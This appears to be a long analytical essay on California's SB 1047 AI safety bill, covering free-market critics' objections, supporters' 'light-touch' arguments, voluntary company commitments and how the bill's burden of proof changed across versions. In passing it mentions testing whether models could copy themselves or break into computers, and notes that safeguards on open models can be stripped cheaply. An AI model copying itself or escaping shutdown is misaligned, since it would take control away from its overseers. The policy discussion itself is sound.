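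Other groups focused more on how fear affects politics. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, the Abundance Institute grants that many critics of AI are level-headed, but objects to others who use "threat inflation" to frighten the public and policymakers into extreme measures. It also faults news coverage for focusing mostly on existential risk. The Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047*, which welcomed the veto, contrasts "visions of robot apocalypse" with a sober assessment of real risks. The complaint also came from outside free-market groups. Context Fund quotes Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren as saying that the bill focused on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks".

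Supporters of regulation often say that AI is unusual because even its makers do not understand how it works. In a discussion with colleagues, Ball replied that this is common at the frontier of technology, and that "part of how you learn how it works is by adopting it". People put electricity into buildings before anyone had discovered the electron, and steam engines were in wide use before thermodynamics explained them.

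Kevin Frazier, the host, objected that nobody had expected mass casualties from electricity. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had written with Ball about the bill, was not sure that was true, and said chemical manufacturing and nuclear technology may have raised similar fears. He thought the uniqueness of the concerns about AI was "somewhat overstated". He added that whether governments should have regulated the earlier technologies differently was a separate question.

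Few of the critics claimed that AI carried no danger. R Street conceded that AI systems "could pose some risk", and the coalition's signatories said they shared the goal of responsible development. Ball wrote that he was "not wedded to open-source frontier AI" and would update his views if new evidence appeared.

Ball argued that the harms covered by the bill were already illegal because they were terrible, and that governments spent considerable resources on preventing them. R Street likewise thought that enforcing existing laws could handle most individual risks without "a new AI czar". Thierer relied on product liability and other existing rules for the activities in which people use AI.

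Ball also told the podcast that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on earlier general-purpose technologies such as computers, electricity or the internal combustion engine, and regulates each in "a thousand different ways" according to what people do with it. He expected AI policy over the next decade to consist mostly of repairs to existing laws. ALEC Action would accept new rules where they were absolutely necessary, provided they were narrow, dealt with concrete harms and punished the wrongdoer. Its example was sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent.

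From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, a newsletter article written on behalf of the group Alliance for the Future, proposed a rule that, unlike the bill, would favour the developer. If someone misused a model, courts would presume that the user was responsible and the developer was not. The presumption would be rebuttable, meaning that evidence could overturn it. Like the bill, this rule concerns the burden of proof, but it would apply in a lawsuit after the harm. The article left room for different treatment of agents, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

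### What the bill would have cost

Ball thought the losses would be large and mostly invisible. Many Americans might tell a pollster they supported SB 1047, he said on the podcast, but he was not sure they would support delaying cancer cures by 20 years or solutions to climate change by 30. He did not explain where these figures came from. He argued that ideas "that never made it out of the cradle" have nobody to speak for them when legislators discuss regulation. Thierer had made the same argument about the early internet.

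R Street expected losses in health care, agriculture and transport, and thought China and other countries would benefit while American developers waited for officials. The coalition's signatories warned that progress in science and medicine would slow and, like many opponents, predicted that companies would leave California. They also objected to the cost of following safety guidance from several sources and to the fees that would fund the Frontier Model Division.

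Their objection to the $100 million threshold was more technical. The cost of a training run is not always clear, so they expected the division to spend its time investigating companies' accounts. They also thought the threshold would treat competitors unequally because computing keeps getting cheaper. If one company spent $110 million on a training run in January and a rival performed the same run in July for $90 million, the bill would permanently cover the first model but not the second, though the two might be equally capable. The signatories called this "nonsensical".

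R Street predicted the opposite in its op-ed, that cheaper computing would bring more and more small companies under the bill. That fits the computing threshold but not the $100 million one.

### Where the critics differed

The table compares the main critics by whether they named either doctrine and what they objected to most.

| Critic | Doctrine named | Main objections | Preferred alternative |
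|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter | Precautionary principle | A guarantee before training, liability, cost, harm to open source | Substantial changes or withdrawal |
| R Street Institute, op-ed | Neither by name | State permission, penalties for wrong predictions | Existing law and rules for applications |
| Ball | Both, in separate essays | An impossible guarantee, and later the role of the states | Gradual changes to existing law, with Congress deciding on rules for models |
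| Inserra, for Cato | Both, without discussing SB 1047 | Threats to free expression | Existing law, competition, voluntary norms |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Neither by name | Scope, timing and liability | Federal action on the best parts of the bill |

Mercatus published Thierer's book on permissionless innovation, but it's harder to attribute a position on SB 1047 to the centre. When Ball wrote his February essay, he was at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, and he stated that his newsletter did not represent its views. He had become a research fellow at Mercatus by 5 July, the date of the podcast. By then he was putting more weight on who should decide, and he and Rozenshtein argued that it should be Congress because a California law on AI models would affect the whole country. Ball still wanted state and local governments to deal with matters such as deepfakes,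 and thought the country could benefit from letting states try different approaches.

Context Fund's list of responses to the bill includes a Cato article called *Words to Fear*, whose subtitle adapts a Ronald Reagan joke about federal officials. Cato's fullest statement of permissionless innovation that summer was a briefing paper about speech, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra 2024). The paper uses the term and holds that most uses of AI "should be considered innocent until proven guilty", especially those that involve expression.

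David Inserra worried mainly that regulation would keep new companies out of the market. He argued that people who dislike one chatbot's politics can easily switch to another, but only if others exist. Heavy rules, in his view, would protect the largest firms and spread their restrictive speech policies. He listed nine federal bodies that already claimed or exercised authority over AI products, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Securities and Exchange Commission. He did accept that autonomous weapons might justify extreme caution, and that companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons.

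Cato has kept to this general position. In September 2026, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) argued that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Two months later, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) called for "sensible, light-touch regulation" from Congress.

Some groups objected mainly to a state acting on its own. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made that case in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), less than two weeks after the bill's introduction. The head of ITIF's Center for Data Innovation later signed the coalition letter. After the veto, R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* urged other states not to copy the bill's approach to models.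 R Street expected the federal government to keep the lead on frontier model safety through a new institute that was already working with developers on testing, although R Street had reservations about that institute's legal basis.

Hammond was the closest of these critics to the bill's supporters. He wrote that the bill would have been "perfectly sensible" if it had only required safety tests and reports for the largest models, aimed at the most severe risks. He accepted that dangerous capabilities were coming and that the state might sometimes restrict what developers could release. He was even willing to impose security requirements before a large training run. His case therefore did not depend on a general presumption in favour of new technology or on denying the dangers.

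He objected to particular provisions. The version that passed the Senate in May covered any model with "similar general capability" to one above the computing threshold. He thought this vague wording could let regulators reach much smaller models, and he wanted the legislature to delete it. He also opposed funding the Frontier Model Division through fees on AI companies, because an industry can more easily influence an agency that depends on it for money. He praised the whistleblower protections as "good and sorely needed", but he did not think they made up for the rest of the bill.

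## The safety advocates' case that the bill was light-touch

Supporters of SB 1047 rejected the free-market critics' claim that it made developers ask for permission or guarantee the impossible. The best-known statement of the supporters' case is Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), sent to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 7 August. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard, and Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The four called the bill "a remarkably light-touch piece of legislation" relative to the scale of the risks. They thought that leaving out its basic measures would be a historic mistake, and that this would become more obvious within a year.

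### What the bill did not demand

The professors gave four grounds for calling it light-touch:

- The bill created no licensing regime, so a company would not need a licence to develop AI in the way that a doctor needs one to practise.
- Developers did not need a government agency's permission before they trained or deployed a particular model.
- Companies would assess the risks of their models themselves.
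- Companies would not be strictly liable if a catastrophe occurred.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. Under ordinary negligence, the person suing also has to show that the defendant was careless. If someone used a model to shut down a power grid, a strictly liable developer would have to pay once a court found that the model had caused the damage. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would also have had to show that the developer had failed in its duties.

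Scott Wiener had made much the same case in May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that influential people in AI had urged him to include automatic liability, a state licence for frontier models and a right for any member of the public to sue, and that he had rejected all three. OpenAI opposed the bill, but its head, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing in testimony to the US Senate in 2023, so on this point the bill was milder than his own proposal.

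Wiener described the duties as conditional. A developer had to test its model for a few extremely dangerous capabilities, and if it found none, it was "in the clear". If it found one, it had to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, but not to eliminate it, which he agreed would be impossible. He also responded to the fear of prison that Dean Ball and others had raised, writing that perjury means lying intentionally, so nobody would be convicted for an honest mistake.

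The four professors described a heavier bill than the one the legislature passed. On 7 August the bill still included the Frontier Model Division and perjury penalties. Wiener agreed to remove both a week later, according to Pluribus News' *AI 'doomsday' bill survives crucial Calif. test*.

In June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". They cited the $100 million threshold, the limits on the shutdown duty, and the similarity between the bill's risk assessments and those developers already claimed to do. They called this the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

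In the same analysis, the staff conceded one of the critics' main points. They wrote that asking developers to certify a model's safety before the model existed was confusing, and they proposed abolishing the limited duty exemption. But they also proposed that, from 2028, developers be required to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The auditor would have been a private firm, so this was not literally government permission, but a developer could not have released its model without the certificate. The final bill replaced this requirement with a yearly audit, so the professors' first two grounds fit the final text better than they fit the June proposal.

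### Promises the companies had already made

Wiener also argued that the largest developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required. Representative Zoe Lofgren had written to him objecting that the bill focused on hypothetical risks and relied on standards that did not yet exist. In his reply of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he told her that the bill's core requirement was for the largest labs to carry out safety evaluations they had "repeatedly committed to perform". He wrote that the public should not have to rely on promises that nobody could enforce.

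The earlier promises date from July 2023, when leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). The companies agreed to red-team major new models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harmful things. Testers would pay particular attention to whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, or copy itself. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations.

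Sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, this commitment was stricter than the final SB 1047, which would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model but not from training one.

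| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases | Risk assessment before deployment, and during development where appropriate | Assessment before release or wider use |
| Security | Safeguards for unreleased weights | Safeguards for unreleased weights | Protection against theft and misuse, and the ability to shut down |
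| Written plan | Published safety procedures | Published framework, with thresholds the company sets | Safety and security protocol, with a redacted public copy |
| If severe risk remains | No specific rule | No development or deployment | No release |
| Outside checks | External testers | Outside evaluators where appropriate | Yearly audit, whistleblower protection |
| If the company breaks its word | No penalty | No penalty | The attorney general can sue |

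The last two rows contain most of what the bill would have added, and Lessig thought they explained the industry's opposition. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024), he noted that every company training models of this size would say it already had safety protocols. He wrote that the bill "makes real what the companies say they are already doing", because auditors would review the protocols and employees could report a company that ignored them. Wiener also wanted a law because he expected growing competition to put companies under more pressure to cut corners, and a company that kept its promises could lose ground to one that didn't.

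Later evidence supports Lessig's suspicion of voluntary promises. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the framework they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the other twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

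These findings strengthen the argument for a law but weaken the claim that SB 1047 would have required little of companies. If companies were already testing thoroughly and following clear plans, the bill would have burdened them little and changed little. If their plans were vague, it would have required them to write specific ones and answer for them in court, which is a bigger change than "codifying" a promise suggests.

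### Acting before the science is settled

In mid-August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him in its current form. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered them and Nancy Pelosi in *Setting the Record Straight* (Gandhi). He called the bill a "light-touch regulatory regime" and took their main argument to be that legislators should learn more about AI safety and testing before acting. He replied that waiting for perfect information about a risk before reducing it "simply does not hold water". He added that young people had warned about social media for years, that governments had done little until the damage was visible, and that young people now wanted action "before the harms have occurred".

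Gandhi also disputed the members' claim that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. He said that the bill did not require developers to follow it, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had issued detailed guidance in July. Wiener was more careful in his letter to Lofgren, calling the July document a draft. He added that legislators would never pass anything if they insisted on complete clarity about standards first.

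The members had written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Lessig replied that nobody claimed such casualties had happened, since the bill was meant to prevent them, and asked whether the lack of mass casualties from bioengineering was a reason not to regulate it. His reply works against anyone who demands a disaster as proof, but it doesn't help much against someone who asks for evidence short of a disaster, such as tests showing that models give real help to weapon-makers.

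### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Supporters often compared AI with industries that have strict safety rules. The four professors wrote that industry and governments had made aeroplanes and medicines remarkably safe through deliberate effort, and that the results were "horrific" when regulators let Boeing regulate itself. They complained that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. They also thought basic safety checks would help AI commercially by giving the public the same kind of trust that makes people willing to board aeroplanes.

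The comparison fits badly with the professors' own four grounds. In the United States, a company generally can't sell a new airliner or medicine until a federal agency has approved it. If the state should treat AI in the same way, a bill that required no approval falls well short. Boeing is also an odd example to support a bill that relied on companies' own assessments. Bengio's op-ed *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) has the same problem, since he praised the bill for relying on self-assessment and then wrote in the next paragraph that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". The most charitable reading is that companies would assess themselves, but auditors, whistleblowers and the attorney general could check those assessments.

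Russell had asked for much more in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he proposed requiring developers to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release, as with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. At a minimum, they would have to prove that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information or defame real people. Every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that let regulators switch it off. SB 1047 did not require developers to give regulators such proof or to be able to shut down copies that other people were running.

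Free-market critics respond to the comparison by arguing that approval regimes are themselves too slow. Officials hear from people injured by a bad drug but seldom from patients whom a delayed drug would have saved, so they have a reason to err on the side of delay. Adam Thierer objects to such rules even for medical devices, so he would be unlikely to accept them as a model for software. Ball's warning about late cancer cures reflects the same concern.

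Bengio accepted that caution could delay benefits. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024), a July essay, he wrote that it might be worthwhile to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" and use the time to learn how to control AI. He thought medical breakthroughs that doubled life expectancy would not be worth much if they came with a risk that everyone would die or lose their freedom. He and Ball both consider the patients who would wait longer for treatment, but they disagree about how long the wait would be and how likely the disaster is.

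Slowness is a serious objection to Russell's proposal, under which every release would wait for a regulator. It is a weaker objection to SB 1047, which would have let developers release models without waiting for an official to act. A developer's own testing and paperwork, and its lawyers' fear of being sued, could still have caused delay.

### What "light-touch" could mean

Supporters called the bill "light touch" throughout their campaign, but they meant different things by it. Sometimes they meant that the bill covered few firms. Wiener said he wanted it to be "light touch" and to apply only to the "absolute largest models", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and supported the bill, argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the $100 million threshold limited it to "a handful of big companies", and that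 nobody who spends that much on computing can claim to be small.

This is largely right, and people can accept it whatever they think of the dangers of AI. But a law that covers only one company can still burden it severely. A rule for a few developers can also affect the many smaller businesses that build on their models, which is why critics worried about open-source AI. Wiener replied that almost all of those businesses would have no duties under the bill.

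At other times supporters meant that the duties were modest. The professors wrote that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, and the Assembly committee's analysis noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Lessig compared the duties with the reasonable care that American businesses in general already have to take to avoid unreasonable risks. He asked which other industry could release a product that created unreasonable risks of mass casualties without facing regulation or liability. One can judge whether the duties were modest from the bill's wording and the cost of complying with it, without knowing how dangerous AI will become.

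The professors' own claim was that the bill was light *relative to the scale of the risks*, and that does require a view of the risks. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the duties would cost the industry $10 million a year, that a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and that the duties would cut its probability by a tenth. The expected benefit in a year is then the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by one tenth, multiplied by $100 billion:

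| Yearly chance of catastrophe without the bill | Expected yearly benefit | Benefit compared with the $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | Ten times the cost |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | Equal to the cost |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | A hundredth of the cost |

The duties are the same in every row, but a person who accepts the first row will think the bill is well worth its cost and may want a stricter one, while a person who accepts the last will think it a waste of money. The professors wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify testing and precautions. Ball, who had called parts of the bill science fiction, did not accept that, so their claim gave him no reason to think the bill was light.

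They wrote that if the risks really were science fiction, as doubters claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for mitigating them. This argument works for the bill's liability provisions, because a company that is sure its model will never cause a catastrophe should expect to pay no damages for one. But the company would still have to pay for tests, audits and annual statements. Wiener acknowledged this in May when he wrote that if models never became dangerous, developers would have "minimal obligations under this bill beyond testing".

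### Supporters who thought it too weak

Some of the bill's supporters thought it had become too light. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* just after Wiener settled the August amendments. He complained that the state could now use the bill only "after something really bad happens", and he feared that companies worth billions would easily defeat the reasonable care standard. He also thought the bill was too narrow because it did little about bias or disinformation. He still supported it because it protected whistleblowers and might deter some carelessness by making clear that companies could be liable.

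Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, made a similar complaint in *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024). They compared the amended bill to holding an offshore drilling company accountable for negligence only after an oil spill. They hoped legislators would build on the bill if it passed, but worried that legislators would think they had dealt with AI and move on.

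Marcus, Eleveld and Jaisimha somewhat overstated the change, since the developer's duties still applied before any harm and the attorney general could still seek penalties over an imminent risk. But the state could no longer penalise a developer merely for careless practices that had not yet hurt anyone or created an imminent danger. On that point, the August amendments moved the bill towards the free-market groups' preference for a state that acts mainly after harm.

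Casey Mock, who headed policy work at the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, told Pluribus News that the bill's scope was too narrow and its accountability measures were "too performative relative to the compliance burden imposed". A law can be both burdensome and weak if it makes companies produce a lot of paperwork that nobody uses to hold them accountable.

### Whether they embraced precaution

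The bill's supporters seldom used the term "precautionary principle" in their campaign, and asked instead for "common-sense precautions" or "guardrails". But Bengio argued in his July essay that rational decision-making under this much uncertainty "leads to the precautionary principle", and that people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. This puts the burden of proof in the argument on those who see no danger, which is the reverse of Thierer's starting point. It still differs from a legal rule that makes a developer prove safety to an official.

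In his Senate statement, Russell took a fully precautionary position. He wanted to place the onus on developers, which applies the Wingspread participants' burden of proof to AI. The Assembly committee's staff quoted a similar principle from TechEquity, an advocacy group, that the burden of proof "must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers" to show that their tools do no harm. They also quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

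Gandhi's position was closer to the weak version of the precautionary principle. His refusal to wait for perfect information is almost a paraphrase of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, and he didn't ask anyone to prove a model safe. Wiener took a similar position, telling Lofgren that, given the evidence, it was "appropriate for lawmakers to proceed with caution". He cited evidence including warnings about biological weapons from experts and AI companies.

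Wiener also called the risks "very tangible", which is one of the terms in Thierer's exception for catastrophe. Another term, "immediate", was harder to apply, because Wiener had written in May that the most powerful models did not yet have the dangerous capabilities the bill addressed, and that the next generation probably wouldn't either. If a harm has to be immediate to justify precaution, the bill came too early by Wiener's own account. But he thought it sensible to have the rules in place before the capabilities arrived.

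Wiener and Gandhi supported precaution in the weak sense and denied, correctly on their reading, that the bill contained the strong form. Russell and Bengio held stronger views but could consistently support the same bill. Their views still gave critics a reason to look beyond the bill's text, because both men signed a letter that called SB 1047 a "first step", and Russell had already described an eventual regime in which regulators decide which systems companies may release.

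After the veto, Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller measures, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency rules, and seeking agreement on each. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and drew on anonymous accounts from other supporters, was sceptical. Its author wrote that the bill "already was the compromise", since supporters had watered it down, and that the largest companies had ignored the concessions.

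## Whether the bill made developers prove safety

Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof that people often confuse. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt. A restaurant that has to log its fridge temperatures carries only a burden of production, because if the city sues it for breaking hygiene rules, the city has to persuade the court. A drug company carries both burdens, because it has to run trials and convince a regulator before it can sell a drug.

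Free-market critics mostly argued that SB 1047 treated AI developers like drug companies, which must prove a product is safe before selling it. Whether they were right depends on which version of the bill they were reading, because Wiener and the legislature changed nearly every relevant provision between February and August 2024.

### Four versions of the duty

In the table, "the division" means the Frontier Model Division.

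| | As introduced, February–March | Senate version, April–May | June and July | Final, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to show | That the model would lack hazardous capabilities or, if it could not show this, that it had a protocol and safeguards against critical harm | The same, but it could skip the question about capabilities before training | That its protocol would keep it from producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | That it had taken reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
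| When | Before training, and again after it | Before training, and again after it | Protocol before training, assessment before release | Protocol before training, assessment before release |
| To whom | The division, by certificate | The division, by certificate | The division, by certificate, and from 2028 an accredited auditor under the June text | The attorney general, by a statement after release, and a yearly auditor |
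| How convincingly | Enough to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | The same in April, "reasonable assurance" by 5 June | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who had to persuade a court | The attorney general, except perhaps on whether a developer qualified for the exemption | The attorney general, with the same possible exception | The attorney general | The attorney general |

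The last row follows from California's ordinary rule for civil cases, under which the party that sues has to prove its claim, usually by showing that it is more likely true than not. The enforcement sections of the California Legislature's April and final texts leave that rule in place. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June version mentions no exception to it. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records a further amendment on 3 July, but reasonable assurance remained the standard until August.

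### The exemption and its alternative

The March version required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could make a positive safety determination, but the answer could be no. In April the legislature changed "shall" to "may" and renamed the provision the limited duty exemption, so a developer no longer had to decide this before training. It could train the model under the bill's other duties, test the finished model and claim the exemption then. It could also release a model that never qualified for the exemption, as long as it put reasonable safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained.

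Developers who could not determine that a model was safe before training it could still train it without the exemption, and a whole subdivision of the bill set out what they had to do. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies overlooked this when they argued that the bill left developers in "a perpetual catch-22", because they had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had determined that it was safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in April that the bill did not require the determination before training, and that it expected most developers to be unable to make it by then. In June the Assembly committee's staff quoted a later version of the objection and agreed that it described an impossible position, but the Senate committee had the better reading.

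But that route was demanding. Besides the duties Ball had listed, such as following all official guidance, a developer without the exemption needed a written protocol before training. Under the April text, the protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The protocol also had to meet any further criteria the division set.

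So the division had real influence over what developers did, although it could not refuse a certificate or block a model. R Street overstated the division's power by describing state permission "at every turn" and by claiming that the division would control a kill switch. Under the April text, only a court could order a shutdown, in a case brought by the attorney general, and the division would advise the attorney general on possible violations. Ball was more accurate in saying that a developer had to show safety or accept close supervision.

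Qualifying for the exemption was hard but probably possible. A developer could compare its model with a smaller one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or with one that already had an exemption. The new model qualified if it would do worse on every relevant benchmark and was no more capable in general. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. A risk was foreseeable under the bill if another developer of a comparable model, a government standards body or a testing organisation cited by such a body had identified it by the time of release.

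The definition of a hazardous capability also weakens Ball's example of the email to a wastewater plant's employees, because it covered only harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. GPT-4 was not a covered model, since the largest models at the time had used only about a tenth of the threshold, and a hacker with decent English could have written the email unaided. Ball's general worry about unexpected abilities still holds, because nobody could be sure what a model ten times larger could do.

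The exemption did put some of the burden of proof on developers. A developer that was still unsure of its model's capabilities did not qualify. American courts also often require whoever claims an exemption from a law to prove that it applies, so a company sued by the attorney general for having no protocol might have had to prove that it was exempt. This burden is the best support for the critics' charge in the bill's early versions, but it affected only developers that chose to claim the exemption.

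### What its removal did to costs

Wiener agreed to remove the exemption at the Assembly committee's hearing on 18 June, according to CalMatters. The committee's staff found the exemption confusing and thought it contradicted the bill's premise. They reasoned that if models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them from all the main duties.

The June text removed the exemption, which critics had attacked more than any other provision, but this also increased some developers' obligations. Suppose a company trained a very large model that could only forecast the weather. Under the April text, it could have certified that the model would not help anyone build a weapon. It would then have avoided the protocol, the special security measures, the shutdown capability and the annual certificates, although it would still have had to report some kinds of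 incident. The June text required all of these even for a harmless model.

The change mattered less for developers of general-purpose chatbots. The Senate committee had already predicted that most developers would fail to qualify before training, so they would have been writing protocols anyway. The June amendments also helped them by deleting the rule against starting to train while an unreasonable risk remained, and by replacing the duty to implement all guidance with a duty only to "consider" it.

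### Certifying before training and before release

Samuel Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in late May, objected more to the timing of certification than to certification itself. He would have accepted security requirements before training, but wanted any safety certification to wait until the model was deployed.

This distinction follows from what a developer can know at each stage. Before training, it can show that its servers are secure and that it can switch the model off. But it cannot reliably predict specific abilities, as Ball had argued. Wiener himself conceded in his explanation to the Senate committee that performance on individual tasks was less predictable than average performance, and the danger might lie in a single task, such as designing a pathogen. A certificate made before training is therefore largely a forecast. After training, the developer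 can test for such an ability directly and certify what it found.

Hammond's one mistake about the Senate version was to write that the developer had to make its determination before training, without mentioning its second chance afterwards. He was right, though, that the version put too many duties at the wrong stage. A developer had to decide before training whether an unreasonable risk remained, and its protocol had to identify specific tests and the results that would be sufficient.

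To address these problems, the legislature in June dropped the rule against starting to train, and in August it moved the duty to record specific tests from before training to before deployment. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing can be iterative, so a developer may not be able to specify its tests at the start.

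The final text came close to Hammond's proposal. Before training, a developer needed security, a way to shut the model down, and a written protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess the trained model. The protocol still had to set out measures that, if they worked, would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model. A developer could write these measures without knowing what its model would do.

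### Whether reasonable assurance was a guarantee

*Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which the Washington policy research organisation Brookings published two days before the veto, compared several of the opponents' claims with the bill's wording. Opponents had said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their models would cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that nobody could give such a guarantee, but pointed out that the bill, as it stood when the researchers wrote, did not require one. It required reasonable assurance, which under the bill's text "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

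The standard required less than a guarantee that nobody would misuse the model. The developer needed only reasonable assurance, so it could have some remaining doubt. It also needed that assurance only about *unreasonable* risk, so the model could still carry some risk.

The bill's 5 June text already included the definition of reasonable assurance. The coalition of free-market groups still described the exemption as a guarantee in its 14 June letter. That description was wrong for the version then before the legislature.

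The Assembly committee's staff also used such language, in the same June analysis in which they called the bill's requirements "not onerous". They wrote that a developer would be responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of its model after other people had fine-tuned it, but doubted that this was possible. A developer remained responsible until someone else had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, which is 30 percent of the threshold for a new covered model.

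Much less fine-tuning than that can change how a model behaves. The staff cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to affect a model after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the original amount. A developer would therefore have had to consider a vast range of changes that strangers might make. Read literally, the final text reduced this problem by excluding cheaply fine-tuned copies from its definition of a derivative, but the protocol still had to address the risks of later modification.

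Showing that a model was safe would have been harder for developers of open models. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that published its weights therefore could not rely much on those safeguards and would have needed evidence that the underlying model was not too dangerous. Brookings accepted that the bill would discourage open release if a jury thought it careless to release dangerous capabilities without restriction, but added that existing tort law might already have the same effect.

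The April text defined a full shutdown as covering all copies on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying who. Hammond's reading that the shutdown duty reached every copy was therefore natural, and later amendments fixed the wording. Brookings was less reliable on this duty, writing that versions before June had unambiguously limited it to models under the developer's control.

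### From assurance to care

In August Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, which Calvin defined as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The new standard depended on how the developer behaved rather than on how confident the evidence made it. Because testing methods were immature, a company might run every test a sensible expert could suggest and still be unsure about its model. It would have had trouble meeting the assurance standard, but its testing might well have counted as reasonable care.

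Brookings thought reasonable assurance was probably a stricter standard than reasonable care, but also a less familiar one. Courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years, so companies and judges have precedents to work from. Brookings expected the change to reasonable care to produce less rigorous safety practices and more legal certainty. It also thought the false claims about guarantees had probably contributed to the change.

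The final text listed factors a court should consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of which was conclusive. They included the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how both compared with the practices of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The formal burden of persuasion would have stayed with the state, but the developer's duty to produce evidence would have made that burden easier to meet. The attorney general could have used the developer's own protocol and test records in court, and a company with thin records would have struggled to answer even a fairly weak case.

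The ban on release could also have applied to careful developers. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer could not release a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. On a literal reading, a company that tested with great care could still break this rule if its tests missed the danger. A court might have judged the risk by what the company could have known at the time, but the wording left this open.

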